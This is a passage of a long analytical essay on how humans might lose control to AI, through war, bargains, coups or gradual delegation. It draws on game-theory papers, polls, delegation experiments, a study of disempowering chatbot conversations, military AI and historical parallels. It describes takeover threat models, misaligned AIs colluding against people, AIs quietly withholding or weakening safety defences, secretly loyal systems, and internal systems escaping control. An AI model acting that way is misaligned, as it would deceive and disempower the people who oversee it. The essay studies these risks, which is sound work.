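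Yet both sides would prefer a deal in which the AI gets 0.2 each year. People would have 1.6 in total instead of 1.44, and the AI would have 0.4 instead of the 0.16 it could expect from a war this year. But the AI could break the agreement next year and demand more, so in this example people start the war, much as Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 before Iraq could build a weapon. Some possible bargains would themselves shift power, because an AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker, as do people who let an AI improve itself.

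Goldstein adds that such a war would be hard to limit. Human armies sometimes spare cities and civilians because they have their own to protect, but AI systems might have neither, and many of their data centres are in human cities. His remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, capping how fast they grow, and perhaps giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. The cap would help most with the broken promise, because if the AI's chance of winning rose only from 10 to 20 percent, people could count on up to 0.84 next year and would have no reason to attack.

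### Legal rights as a peace offer

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the legal rights that let strangers do business, including the rights to own property and make contracts. They begin with a game in which people and an AI each choose whether to attack. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000.

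Trade could change this by making peace more valuable. If mutual peace were worth a hypothetical 6,000 to each side, neither would want to attack a peaceful partner. Each would still attack if it expected the other to, but with these numbers peace is the better choice as long as the chance of being attacked is below one half. Rights could help keep the chance below that level, because an AI that can own things and sue people who cheat it has something to lose.

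The proposal's main attraction is that it doesn't require anyone to solve alignment. But owning property would raise the AI's chance of winning as well as the value it gets from cooperating. In the earlier inequality, raising C from 30 to 60 achieves nothing if the AI uses its new wealth to raise *p* from 0.25 to 0.65.

People might also offer AI systems too little to prevent a takeover. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who has argued for trying to make deals with AI, raised this in the comments under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He thought it less than 50 percent likely that people would make a credible offer of a large share of all future resources, even if such an offer would work. Tom Davidson replied that a few people could make an offer without everyone's agreement, and that it needn't be large if the AI cares less about each extra bit of wealth. For example, if an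 AI valued a share of resources by the square root of its size, owning 36 percent would be worth 60 percent as much to it as owning everything, while an AI that valued a share in proportion to its size would need 60 percent.

The AI might not believe the offer. Davidson thinks people have an advantage in making credible offers, because they can rely on courts they are committed to upholding, while an AI plotting a takeover is planning to break the law and so makes a poor partner for other plotters. Finnveden doubts that a few individuals could grant rights that later governments would be unlikely to reverse. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argues that people can't make a genuine deal with a superintelligence, since they couldn't enforce its promises and any tools it gave them for checking its conduct might be rigged. Deals therefore look most useful with roughly human-level systems, and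 people would have to establish a record of keeping them before they badly needed an AI to trust them.

### Coups with AI

People using obedient AI systems could take power without consent, as could a misaligned AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might do this. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and those helpers could refuse, desert or reveal the plot. If AI systems could do the helpers' work, the plotters would need almost no one else.

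A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If each helper has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 helpers and 82 percent with 20.

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. The first is AI that is openly loyal to a particular leader. A president who replaced officers with machines that took orders only from the presidency would remove the people most able to refuse orders. The second is secret loyalty, where systems seem to serve the government or the public until the person who tampered with them calls on them. As AI does more of the work of building its successors, it could pass such a loyalty on to them without anyone noticing. The third is exclusive access, which would let a few people at a company or in a government use far more capable AI than anyone else had, so that others couldn't respond in time.

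The first factor is mostly a danger from heads of state, while the other two are also dangers from inside AI companies. Solving alignment only in the narrow sense of making AI obedient would help the plotters, unless developers also trained the systems to refuse unlawful orders. But the plotters would have to trust AI with enormous power, with few people left to check what it did, so an attempted human coup could easily turn into an AI takeover.

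### Whether rival AI systems would check one another

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in July 2025 that most of these scenarios are less frightening if no single system or group gets far ahead. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its bad ending, the leading AI systems win the trust of governments and then kill nearly everyone in 2030.

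Buterin objects that the leading AI in this story gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. In the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can protect buildings against disease. He thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage in computer security too, because developers will be able to find the bugs in their code before releasing it. He wants people to have their own AI, loyal to them, to protect them against manipulation. The defences wouldn't have to be perfect, since an AI already in a comfortable position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

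Abram Demski pointed out that AI would be designing these defences. If all the best systems belonged to one coalition, they could quietly fail to produce the defence that mattered, or produce a poor version of it. As a check, Davidson suggested having human experts and the AI separately list the 50 most promising defence projects. It would be suspicious if the AI left out a great idea that the experts had thought of. Kokotajlo doubted that people would act on the suspicion. He said that OpenAI isn't doing most of what outside experts would recommend to prevent a concentration of power, and that nobody can use this to build agreement that the company is dangerous.

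Kokotajlo expects reality to be messier than the scenario and agrees that building one dominant AI is not the only way forward. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other while AI rapidly improved itself. But at least one of them would need an aligned system, and he expects that aligning one would set a company back by more than three months. He thinks even a six-month lead would probably be too much for the others to overcome. Davidson thought six months wouldn't matter much if the leader needed years to build factories and robots. That seems right for an attack that depends on physical industry, but less so for one that depends on persuading a government.

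Finnveden expects that several misaligned superintelligences, even if they were rivals, would join forces against people and divide the gains if there were no aligned one to oppose them. Another commenter, GideonF, suggested that one of them might do better by siding with people. If three AI systems would otherwise get a third each, an offer of 80 percent from people would be worth more to any of them that saw at least a 42 percent chance of people keeping their word.

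Davidson adds that a single informer could expose the whole conspiracy. If ten systems each had an independent 10 percent chance of informing, at least one would inform 65 percent of the time. If the ten were so alike that they all made the same choice, the figure would be 10 percent. Demski expects the systems to be similar even if there are hundreds of companies, because the companies use similar methods and data. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes two ways in which such systems might side with each other without making a deal. They might have similar values by default, or some might want AI to hold power, regardless of which AI it was.

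Competition protects better against a coup, or against one rogue system, than against a fault that all the systems share. The market is competitive at the moment. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of capabilities and was three points behind on another. At least among the models on sale, this is the close race Kokotajlo hoped for, but capability scores don't measure whether any of the models is aligned.

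## How readily people give decisions to AI: surveys, experiments and practice

An AI system that seized power wouldn't need anyone's permission. The other routes to AI control require people to give up decisions, willingly or under pressure, so it matters how readily they already do so. In polls, most people object to AI running society, but some people ask a chatbot whether to leave their partner and then follow its advice.

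### What people tell pollsters

The newest figures on handing decisions to AI come from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that asked a nationally representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026) published the results on 28 November in *Building an unpopular world*. Of those polled, 68 percent said humans should make all major decisions, 67 percent viewed an AI-run future negatively, and 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Even more, 72 percent, opposed legal rights for AI, which Salib and Goldstein propose as a peace offer.

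Teslo concludes that Americans reject AI whether it goes well or badly. The poll supports that, but people can dislike a future and still accept it. The lab employee in Teslo's earlier essay also disliked permanent rule by AI, but he was resigned to it, partly because he feared extinction more. Someone who thought those were the only two options might answer this poll as the majority did and still accept handing control to AI.

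Most respondents in two polls from September 2026 also wanted limits on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken from 24 to 28 September. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which is the reason President Trump gives for not slowing down. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Fifty-eight percent said companies shouldn't build it, and 61 percent thought humans would keep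 little or no control over it if they did.

The share of people who say they want to stop AI depends heavily on the options a poll offers. In the Blue Rose poll, 58 percent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Quinnipiac University's national poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, offered four choices. In that poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

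The public also seems more afraid of people using AI than of AI itself. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent more about autonomous agents, while 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a CBS News (2026) poll of American adults from 13 to 15 May, 78 percent said AI companies were encouraging AI's use to "give themselves more power". However, *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), reports that when voters have to choose, they lean towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control as the greater worry.

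### Better decisions, but not on my behalf

The argument for handing control to AI assumes that people should entrust government to whoever governs best. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) came close to testing whether people accept this when it surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries for the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. Of those surveyed, 36.6 percent said AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But only 3.7 percent most wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, fewer than the 8.4 percent who wanted another person to do it. About half wanted to decide for themselves, with an AI explaining the issues.

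CIP also asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6 percent said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 percent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Many agreed that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected. Most of these people seem to want more from government than accurate decisions.

The sample was young and online, with 67 percent under 35, and CIP warns that it doesn't represent any country. The figures also vary. In CIP's *Democracy and AI*, a review of the previous year's survey rounds, 58 percent thought AI could make better decisions than their *local* representatives. It also found that 28 percent thought an AI system should set aside the rules, or go against the authorities, when it works out that the result would be better. Even that minority would give a politician who offered to let AI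 overrule the bureaucracy a fair number of supporters to start with.

Low trust in politicians probably makes people more willing to give decisions to AI. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 percent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* shows that this trust doesn't extend to the companies that make the chatbots, which is odd, since those companies decide how the chatbots behave.

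### What people will pay to keep a decision

People can tell a pollster for free that humans should stay in charge, but in some experiments participants had to pay to stay in charge themselves.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Participants also estimated how likely they and their partner were to get it right. Based on these estimates, they would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. The average participant gave up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to keep control.

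Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured the same thing more indirectly. Participants playing a boss stated the minimum effort they required from a subordinate before they would hand over a decision. At that minimum, the boss should have found keeping the decision and delegating it equally attractive. Later the researchers offered the same people the gambles they had faced under each option as plain lotteries, with no decision attached. Participants valued the delegation gamble about 17 percent more highly on average, so they had been demanding extra money to give up the decision.

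These premiums are not very large. A person who would earn $100 by delegating a decision keeps it only if deciding for herself would earn at least $92 at a premium of 8 percent, or $85 at 15 percent. If the $100 comes from an AI that does 20 percent better than she does, deciding for herself would earn about $83, so she delegates. The stakes in these experiments were small and the other party was human, so people might demand far more before letting a machine run their country. Firms, however, may be unable to afford even a modest premium. In the two-firm game, a firm that keeps sign-off after its rival has dropped it earns 4 instead of 7, or 43 percent less.

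### When people prefer a machine's judgment

Experiments have found that people sometimes distrust algorithms and sometimes prefer their advice, though psychologists long thought that people were biased against machines. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They forgave the human's mistakes more easily. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Experienced professionals gave it less weight, which made them less accurate.

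*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, partly reconciles these results. It found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. People may therefore be happy for AI to look for fraud in a million transactions and still want a human therapist. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked people how they would want their medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than humans. Only 3 percent wanted AI alone and 14 percent a human alone, while 81 percent wanted both.

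People may want some control over an AI's decisions but settle for very little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants adjust an algorithm's forecasts. These participants were much more willing to use the algorithm, even when they could change its forecasts only slightly, and allowing larger changes made little further difference. A company that wanted customers to accept an AI's decisions could therefore let them make small adjustments.

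### Letting a machine cheat

People may also delegate because it makes bad behaviour more comfortable. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the simplest task, people saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95 percent of those who reported the result themselves were honest. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it by setting a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, and only 12 to 16 percent of them were honest.

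The dial let people profit from a lie without telling it themselves or asking the machine to. Participants who had to write explicit rules for the machine cheated less than those who set a vague goal. When the instructions plainly called for cheating, language models were far more likely to comply than human agents, many of whom refused even though refusing cost them money.

The experiments are better evidence of how delegation changes people's conduct than of how much people want to delegate. But they suggest a motive for delegating that productivity figures would miss. A manager who would be ashamed to cut a widow's benefits might find it easier to tell a system to reduce spending. That manager has a reason to avoid noticing what the system decides, and people need to notice what a system decides before they can keep control of it.

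### What people ask a chatbot to decide

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, is the largest study so far of how people defer to AI in private. Researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the researchers had also worked on "Gradual Disempowerment".

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is a plan to clear a forest. A chatbot might convince someone that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into valuing it less than she otherwise would, or write her a public comment that misstates her view, which she sends because she is short of time. None of these requires her to lose control in the sense used so far, since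 she can close the chat at any time. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself either. A driver with GPS is no more disempowered, by this definition, for having lost the ability to navigate by the stars.

A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, in three forms:

- *Reality distortion*, where Claude might leave a user with false beliefs. In severe cases it confirms delusions, such as a government plot against the user.
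- *Value judgment distortion*, where a user asks Claude to decide what is right or wrong, or whether somebody is a good person.
- *Action distortion*, where a user lets Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages. "Should I send this now?" is mild, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life is severe.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated each form of disempowerment in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including emotional attachment to the chatbot and being in a crisis. Finally, software grouped summaries of similar conversations so researchers could see patterns without reading people's private chats.

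Severe cases were rare. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common form, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe forms each appeared in more than one in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 percent would be 76,000. Someone who had one conversation a day would have about a 24 percent chance of at least one such case in a year if the cases were randomly distributed, which they aren't. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those about health, but in under 1 percent of those about software.

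This seems to conflict with the meta-analysis, in which people preferred humans for personal matters. The people who ask Claude about their marriage may be unusual, or may have nobody else to ask. But those who do ask often hand over much of the decision. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying, and seem to have sent them as written. Others asked whether a partner was manipulative, got a confident verdict, and ended the relationship. In most cases, users asked for this kind of direction themselves, and they seldom argued with the answer.

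The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by cutting off a relative. Most of these users still held the belief. In 0.018 percent, a user regretted an action they had taken, typically complaining that "it wasn't me." Some did so within minutes of sending a message that Claude had drafted.

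Claude's users can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for all three forms. This approval can affect the product, because developers use people's ratings to train models. The researchers also tested a model that scores replies for use in training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the feedback over that year, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, but a change in who leaves feedback could explain it.

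The study can't show how many people Claude has disempowered. It examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't detect whether a user who went through a breakup later regretted it or was glad of it. It also didn't compare what users did with what they would have done after seeking advice from a friend or another source. An AI model produced the ratings, and the check on them was fairly lenient. More than 95 percent fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would meet that standard in all but the severe cases. People who rate a chatbot's replies may also differ from the many who don't.

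People did most of this voluntarily, which is the most useful finding for the question of whether humans would cede control. They let Claude write their love letters, for example, without any pressure from rivals. The gradual view relies heavily on competition, but convenience and flattery seem to be enough to get at least some people to hand over decisions.

### Whether AI could change people's minds

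If most people don't want AI in charge, an AI or its owners might try to persuade them. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, which is stronger evidence of persuasion than a changed answer on a questionnaire.

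Secret persuasion by a chatbot has been much less effective than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, describes an experiment in which 3,160 people were given a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Opinion moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point after eight weeks, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

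Neither study tested whether AI can persuade people to give AI more power, and people might be more suspicious of an AI arguing for its own power. Still, the results suggest that an open campaign for handing over control, with an AI answering each voter's objections, would be more effective than hidden nudging. Opponents could reply to an open campaign, using their own AI if they like, but this would be harder if one company's chatbot held most of the conversations with voters.

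### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement and promised that it would free government tenders from corruption. The press described this as the first cabinet post for a machine. Until then, Diella had helped citizens get documents from the state's online portal. Rama said tender decisions would move to it step by step.

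The decree behind the appointment made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. In law, a human still answers for whatever Diella does, and Rama or a successor can take the job away from it. This is delegation, and so far much of it is for show. The reason Rama gave matters more than the title. He presented a machine as the solution to officials whom people don't trust, and CIP's figures suggest that this would appeal to voters well beyond Albania.

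Diella may not do much to reduce corruption. In December 2025, a court put the head of the state agency that had developed it under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged rigging of tenders. Whatever the outcome of the case, the people who build and configure such a system have many of the opportunities for corruption that the old officials had, and outsiders may find it harder to see what they do.

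### Armed forces

Armies have given AI far more consequential work, with much less publicity. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven system to find and select targets. With it, about 20 people could do work comparable to that of a targeting cell of roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army that has reorganised around the smaller team would find it hard to rebuild the larger one in the middle of a war.

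The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 that an Israeli AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts examine each target independently. If Abraham's sources are right, officers under pressure relied on AI in deciding whom to kill. That is a graver decision than setting a criminal sentence, which 70.6 percent of CIP's respondents would never let AI do.

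The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Few poll respondents have any say in how commanders interpret "appropriate".

### Inside AI companies

AI companies know the risks of their systems better than almost anyone, so their conduct is a good test of whether concern leads to restraint. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September, and that each new version of Claude directly speeds up development of the next. The company's chief executive wrote that "we may want limits" on AI that improves itself, in the same week that he rejected surrendering to AI. He also said the company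 doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he didn't say where the limit should be.

Claude can write 90 percent of Anthropic's code without making 90 percent of the decisions, just as an architect can keep control of a house while builders lay all the bricks. People at Anthropic presumably still choose which experiments to run and which models to release. But we can't tell much from the figure about how much of the code anyone reads, or whether the staff could carry on at a tolerable speed without Claude. Those facts would show whether the company is still in the position our bank was in when it employed people who could judge a loan.

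Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) that companies can use their most capable systems internally long before releasing them, with hardly anyone outside watching. If those systems do AI research, each can help build a better successor, and the company may come to rely on them for work that its staff can no longer follow. Apollo argues that a misaligned system could then use its position to escape human control, or the company could quietly gain so much power that no government could check it. Its proposals include rules on who may use AI inside a company and for what, and disclosure to governments. Without such disclosure, the general public's dislike of superintelligence has no obvious way to influence what companies do internally.

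### Whether reluctance predicts conduct

Americans used AI more even as they worried about it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14 percent in April 2025 to 21 percent that November, while the share who never used it in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 percent. Daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 percent.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults from 16 June to 19 July about their use of AI and their worries about it. Heavy users were nearly as likely as adults overall to say the government had done too little to regulate AI (63 percent versus 68 percent), and just as likely as everyone else to expect AI to harm privacy (69 percent). General pessimism was associated with less use, however. Only 29 percent of heavy users expected AI's overall effect on the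 country to be negative, compared with 54 percent of people who hadn't used it in the past month. The survey doesn't show whether pessimists avoid AI or people come to like what they use.

There are also signs that AI use is falling. The share of adults who told Annenberg that they had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22 percent in the spring to 16 percent in the summer, and the share who hadn't used it at all rose from 16 to 21 percent. Two survey waves are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that use always rises.

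Much of the apparent contradiction disappears once small decisions are separated from large ones. Ortutay and Sanders quote a science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to create assignments and is frustrated that Trump won't regulate it. Letting AI draft a worksheet doesn't commit her to letting it run the school. Her opinion about who should govern is a poor guide to whether she will use AI at work, and the gradual view depends only on such everyday use. By contrast, a government that openly proposed to put AI in charge would be asking for something most people say they oppose. The polls are therefore mainly evidence against a deliberate handover that needs public consent, and hardly evidence at all against a gradual loss of control or a seizure.

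People should be most likely to act on their reluctance about AI when they can refuse something specific. In the four months between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent. Opinion on regulation and on AI's overall effect moved far less. A data centre needs land and usually a permit, so its neighbours can object at a hearing. Companies can gradually give more of their coding to AI without any such hearing.

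## How societies have handled concentrated power

Subjects have often had leverage over their rulers because the rulers needed them, much as neighbours have leverage over the builder of a data centre. In some historical cases, rulers came to need their subjects less. In others, rulers or parliaments gave power to someone useful and then couldn't take it back.

### Rulers who stop needing their people

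Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that relies on AI revenue to a rentier state, such as one that relies on oil. By the usual definition, much of a rentier state's income comes from abroad and goes straight to the government, and only a few people work to produce it.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross explained why an oil-rich state might be undemocratic. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends its money. The government can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, keep independent groups from forming, and pay for more police. Oil wealth may also arrive without the social changes that helped produce democracy elsewhere.

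Ross tested the idea on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy and allowing for income, religion and the country's earlier score. Each extra percentage point of GDP that came from oil exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower five years later. For a state whose oil exports were about 45 percent of GDP, such as Angola or Kuwait, that amounts to roughly 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and mostly pays private growers. Oil seemed to harm democracy most in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new field worth $10 billion a year lowers the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income is $800, but by only 0.16 if it is $8,000.

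Taxes explained only part of oil's estimated effect on democracy. Countries that relied more on ordinary taxes were more democratic, but accounting for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by just 17 percent.

Ross mostly compared different countries, which is the weak point because countries such as Kuwait and Denmark differ in much besides oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times, and Ross reports in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he did this.

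### Whether oil really holds democracy back

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no evidence that oil made countries less democratic. They judged that oil or minerals had helped democracy or made no difference in 45 of the 53 countries that relied on them.

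Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry and took the profits themselves. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries, but after 1980 the other countries did so at more than twice the oil producers' rate. This change is hard to see in Haber and Menaldo's long record because oil hardly mattered for most of the period it covers. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year.

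Andersen and Ross also objected to judging oil's effect on democracy by the history of oil countries alone. Those countries became somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy. Without that comparison, researchers couldn't tell whether oil had slowed democratization.

Missing data caused some of the disagreement over whether oil harms democracy. Dictatorships publish fewer statistics, so researchers who drop every case with a gap end up with too many democracies. Lall, in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* (2017), filled the gaps with statistical estimates and reran seven studies. The recent ones converged on the finding that oil has harmed democracy, but only since the nationalisations. Ross's original result from 2001 no longer held once the gaps were filled.

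If oil money helps autocrats stay in power, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. This is weak evidence on its own, because many countries became more democratic in this period. But after 15 years, their democracy scores were also about 9 points out of 100 above the trend for the group, and about 13 points above it among countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell and protests became more common. Even so, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

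Other researchers doubt that there is a general effect. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), argue that people have mistaken events particular to the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2021), they find that oil's apparent help to autocrats disappears once they account for which states survived. Without oil, a larger neighbour might have absorbed Kuwait or Qatar, and their ruling families would not appear in the data as long-lived autocrats. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find no robust long-run effect on three measures of political freedom. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, argue that the political problems of newly oil-rich Guyana do not stem from oil. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, think the field is perhaps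 further from a consensus than it was a decade earlier.

The cleanest recent evidence comes from Brazil, where a fixed formula divides royalties from offshore wells among municipalities, so mayors can't influence their municipality's share. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) compared 939 municipalities across four elections, using local tax collection before the windfall to measure the strength of local institutions. A large rise in royalties (one standard deviation) raised the mayor's chance of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points where institutions were weak, apparently because mayors spent more on public jobs and campaigns. It had no detectable effect where institutions were strong.

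Oil money therefore probably helps people stay in power if the government controls the money and few others can check its spending. This is a much narrower claim than that rulers stop caring about people they don't need. Norway had a working parliament and an honest civil service when it struck oil in 1969, and it remains a democracy. This is a reason to strengthen courts, auditors and legislatures before most public revenue comes from AI.

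Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, apply the rentier argument to AI and propose that governments tax the use of AI models before they lose the incentive to do so. But a government that relied on this tax would still depend on AI revenue, so the tax might fix the budget without restoring people's influence over the state.

Irwin and colleagues also write that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the Saudis and Omanis. Gulf rulers have mostly kept their citizens comfortable while giving them little say. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents and do most of the work, so the rulers provide for their citizens despite needing little of their labour. This looks much like what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. However, the citizens may owe their comfort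 partly to sharing a religion, a history and sometimes a family with their rulers, and people couldn't count on any of that with AI systems. An oil state also still has to hire soldiers and clerks, whereas an AI-funded state might not, because AI systems could do those jobs.

### Servants who became masters

In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, relied on mamluks for his own protection and for the best part of his army. They were mostly Turkic slaves, bought as boys on the steppe and trained as cavalry. He had good reason to trust them, because they had stayed with him when most of his free troops deserted during his fight for the throne. He could probably have reduced their power while he lived, because he paid them and had other soldiers, but those soldiers had already let him down once.

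Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a crusader army was in the Nile delta, and the mamluks did much to defeat it. They had been loyal to al-Salih, who bought and trained them, but that loyalty didn't pass to his son and heir, Turanshah, who then began to promote his own men over them. By then no other force in Egypt was strong enough to protect Turanshah. The mamluks killed him in May 1250, and mamluk sultans ruled the country until 1517.

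The Merovingian kings of the Franks lost power much more slowly. They let a chief steward, the mayor of the palace, run the royal household, and the job grew to include the royal estates, appointments and eventually the army. In the mid-seventh century, other Franks could still stop a mayor who went too far. When the mayor Grimoald put his own son on one of the Frankish thrones, his rivals in the neighbouring kingdom captured and executed him.

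But several kings inherited the throne as children. Mayors governed on their behalf and used royal land to reward their own followers, so by the time a king grew up, the nobles who might have helped him owed their estates to the mayor. Charles Martel ruled for his last four years without any king. In 751 his son Pippin got the pope's approval, sent the last Merovingian to a monastery and took the crown. Much of this story comes from writers who served Pippin's family and had reason to make the old kings look useless. Still, the mayors clearly held power long before one of them became king.

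The East India Company answered to both English and Mughal rulers, but only the Mughals lost control of it. Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia in 1600, and later charters let it raise troops and make war. India's Mughal emperors let it trade in their territory. In the late 1680s the Company fought the Mughals, lost, and had to beg for pardon and pay a fine. The emperor Aurangzeb could have shut it out for good, but he let it trade again because its trade was profitable and it hardly seemed a threat to an empire with an enormous army.

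By 1765 the Mughal empire had fallen apart, and the East India Company had defeated both the ruler of Bengal and the emperor's forces. The emperor, Shah Alam II, granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, largely in recognition of its victory. Indian taxes now paid the Indian soldiers who kept the Company in power, so Indian rulers could no longer cut off its funds.

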